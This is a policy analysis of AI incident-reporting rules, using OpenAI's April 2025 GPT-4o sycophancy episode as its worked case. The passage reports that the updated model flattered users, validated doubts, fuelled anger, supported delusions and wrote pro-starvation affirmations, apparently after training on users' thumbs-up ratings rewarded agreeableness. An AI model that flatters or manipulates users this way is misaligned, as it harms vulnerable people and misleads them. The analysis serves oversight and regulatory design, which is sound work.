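OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

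OpenAI wrote that the updated model, besides flattering users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Users complained widely, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that ChatGPT had supported "outright delusions". When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

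Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for excessive agreement. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

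Those reactions were a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of feedback, which would naturally favor a more agreeable model.

No AI law required OpenAI to report any of this in April 2025. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques already applied, but it does not itself require reports. The last column below assumes a company released a similar update to a current model after all the listed rules had taken effect.

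| Rule | In force in April 2025? | What a company would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | No; applied from August 2025 | A death or serious illness linked to the update, but probably not the agreeable replies themselves |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Nothing, if the chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| Code of Practice | No; published in July 2025 | An updated Model Report, if the fault seriously undermined the reasons for accepting a risk |
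| Digital Services Act | Yes, but ChatGPT's extra duties start in January 2027 | Possibly a section of the yearly risk assessment |
| Frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | No | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | No; first reports due in July 2027 | The year's total of crisis referrals |

The first row depends on evidence that OpenAI does not seem to have had, since neither of its accounts describes a user who became ill. If a family had written in June to say that a man's psychosis began that weekend, the company would have had to consider whether the update had contributed. The referral count would not have helped, because doubling referrals for four days would have raised the yearly total by only about 1%.

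The four options would have worked as follows:

| Option | When a report would have been due | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wider definition, confirmed harm only | Perhaps never | A case of illness linked to the update |
| Wider definition, including near misses | By 12 May, 15 days after the Sunday | OpenAI's own conclusion that the model was misbehaving |
| Periodic figures | End of July, if a quarterly report is due a month after the quarter ends | Average prevalence from April to June |
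| Tolerance notice | By 29 April, with daily measurement | A sudden rise in harmful replies |
| Open channel | No deadline; complaints could have arrived during the weekend | Users' descriptions and transcripts |

The periodic figures would probably have hidden the fault. If the rate of harmful replies had doubled for four of the quarter's 91 days, the average would have risen by about 4%. A breakdown by version would have shown the problem, but only three months after OpenAI had fixed it.

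A tolerance notice would have worked only if the rule covered sudden spikes. A rule that required a rise to last four weeks would have missed an update that lasted less than a week. The company would also have had to measure the chatbot's replies rather than its users' mental health, which might take weeks to change. Suppose it checks 100,000 conversations a day and normally finds 80 in which the chatbot confirms a delusion. The count varies by about nine from day to day, so a tolerance of 120 would almost never produce a false alarm. If the update doubled the rate, Friday's sample would contain about 160 such conversations. The company would have that result on Saturday, and a three-day deadline would expire on Tuesday 29 April.

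OpenAI could not have sent such a notice, because it was not tracking this behaviour in its releases. With a suitable measure, it might have found the fault even earlier. It had already given the update to a small group of users, and could have checked how often the model agreed with false or dangerous statements as well as whether those users liked the update.

An open channel would have worked well here because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice and mock. A subtler change in the same direction might have pleased nearly everyone and drawn few reports. The channel might also have helped the expert testers if it accepted reports from employees, as at least eight voluntary programmes in American aviation do for different groups of staff. But a tester who only felt that something was off might not have thought it worth reporting, and the authority might not have known what to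 do with the report.

OpenAI publicly explained the failure though no law required it to, first on 29 April and then in much more detail on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. A legal duty would have added little to what the public learned about the cause, but it could require companies to report how many conversations a fault affected and how vulnerable users fared afterwards, which OpenAI did not do in either account. It would also apply to companies that would rather say nothing.

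### Avoiding duplicate reports

If a similar fault led to a hospital admission, the developer, a company using its model, the patient's doctor and the patient's family might all report it, perhaps to different authorities. American cybersecurity rules show how excessive such overlap can become. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, and some of these requirements duplicate one another.

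A shared reporting form would help a new duty fit beside the existing ones. Perset and colleagues at the OECD designed their reporting framework to complement national rules rather than replace them. They chose the form's fields from 88 candidates in four sources, including the OECD's database of product recalls. Anyone can use the form, including a user or a developer's employee, and each report must state how the AI was involved, for example as a direct cause or only a contributing factor.

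Companies reporting harm from chatbots would have to fill in four fields that the form leaves optional: the system's name and version, the organisation behind it, the date of the first known occurrence and the number of people affected. The first three would let an authority match a psychiatrist's report to a developer's notice and file both under one case number. Doctors and families often won't know the version, but the authority could usually work it out from the date. Perset and colleagues expect adopters of the form to make such changes.

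The form would need further changes to cover gradual harm. It has no field for a baseline or a margin of error. It also puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" in one category, which would group a lonely user who came to depend on a chatbot with a criminal who used one for fraud.

In 2026, OpenAI called for common standards for reporting AI incidents. They would cover a fault like the one in GPT-4o only if they included psychological harm and did not require proof that someone had become ill. The harms and thresholds a company wants in the standards therefore matter more than its general support for them.

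The EU is also trying to reduce the number of places where companies send reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would submit information once, and the system would pass it to every authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises this principle as "report once, share many". The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

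The proposed entry point would cover laws on cybersecurity, personal data, financial firms, critical services and electronic identity, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. Incident reports under the AI Act are not included. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add them.

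Several governments opposed a single European system. They thought it too complex and feared that it would endanger national security (Pisonero Hernández, *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*). On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a different position, under which each country would have its own entry point and the EU would run only an information point (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The position is not law. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members agree their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

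National entry points would be less convenient for developers of general-purpose models, who report to the AI Office in Brussels. If legislators added AI incidents to the system, each national entry point would have to forward these reports to the AI Office. Otherwise, a developer would still have to report twice when one event was both a data breach and an AI incident.

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already forwards reports in this way. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the agency responsible. A contact point for chatbots could do the same:

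- A health authority would receive reports of illness and could check the diagnosis.
- A consumer authority would receive reports of unfair tactics, such as a companion app that makes users feel guilty for cancelling a subscription.
- A data protection authority would receive reports about leaks and about how a chatbot uses what people have told it.

One report may need to go to several authorities. For example, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made its excessive agreement with users worse, which would interest both a health authority and a data protection authority.

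A developer would not normally have to notify a data protection authority that a user's delusion was worsening, because that is not a data breach. But if a company had labelled users as delusional in order to count them, a leak of those labels would be a serious breach. Companies currently have 72 hours to report a data breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The member states would extend this to 96 hours and require reports only where a high risk is likely, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Leaked labels about mental illness would very probably meet the higher threshold too.

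### One record for a notice and a risk assessment

A company that has signed the Code of Practice could make a tolerance one of the conditions that oblige it to update its Model Report. Crossing the tolerance would then trigger both a notice and an update, and a single record could serve for both:

1. Before release, the company writes the tolerance, the baseline and the method of measurement into its Model Report.
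2. When the figure crosses the tolerance, the company opens a record with the date, the version, the figure and its margin of error. It sends this to the authority as a short notice.
3. Over the next few weeks, it adds what it has learned about the cause, how many people the change affected and what it has done about it.
4. The completed record becomes the update to the Model Report. If the Digital Services Act applies, the company also uses it in its next yearly assessment.

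In the GPT-4o case, the notice would have contained little more than Friday's figure. OpenAI's 2 May account could then have supplied most of the third step, because it covers the probable causes, the missed warnings and the planned changes. The company would have had to add the number of people affected. The Model Report would also have recorded that some testers had doubts, and the authority could have compared these doubts with the company's reasons for going ahead.

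Using one record would save work and prevent a company from giving different explanations to different authorities. The company would also find it harder to change the baseline unnoticed after a breach, because the old baseline would remain in the record.

Model Reports would not cover some tolerances, because signatories may leave out dependence that involves no manipulator. A company that only builds an app on someone else's model has no Model Report, so it would keep its own record and send a copy to the model's developer, who might be able to fix the cause.

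The public sees more of a Digital Services Act assessment than of a Model Report, so the company and the authority would also need to agree which parts of the record were public. The figure, the date and the version should normally be public, but details that would help someone manipulate users or identify a patient should not.

### Confidentiality and self-incrimination

Users and clinicians need more confidentiality than companies do. A user may not want his employer to know that he became delusional, and a doctor must protect her patient's privacy. But completely anonymous reports would be less useful, because nobody could ask the reporter follow-up questions. The contact point could know who the reporter is and remove the name before passing the report on. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting systems for companies usually identify the company, at least to the authority.

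Some companies would still worry that a report could lead to a fine. Aviation reduced this fear partly by sending reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. An AI law could have companies send prevalence figures to a public health body with no power to punish them, much as California does with its referral counts. But such a body could not make a company withdraw a harmful update. It would need permission to alert a regulator in urgent cases, which could leave companies with some of the same fear.

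Protection from self-incrimination is weaker for companies than for people. The US Supreme Court has long held that a company cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege, although an individual employee can. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 1989 Orkem case that the European Commission could make a company hand over facts and documents in a competition investigation, but could not make it admit an infringement.

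A tolerance notice could preserve that distinction. The company would report that the chatbot confirmed delusions in 160 of 100,000 conversations instead of the usual 80, without having to say whether this broke the ban on manipulative techniques. A wider definition of an incident would make this harder if it relied on legal terms such as "unlawful manipulation".

Legislators could also limit how authorities use a report. Under Germany's data protection law, an authority may use a company's data breach notice to fine the company only with its consent. The authority can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. A similar rule for chatbots would remove one reason not to report, but it should not protect a company that reports late or gives false figures.

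Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. But the physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and a chatbot company's decision would also depend on its share price and its competitors. Compulsory reporting would still need penalties for companies that did not report.
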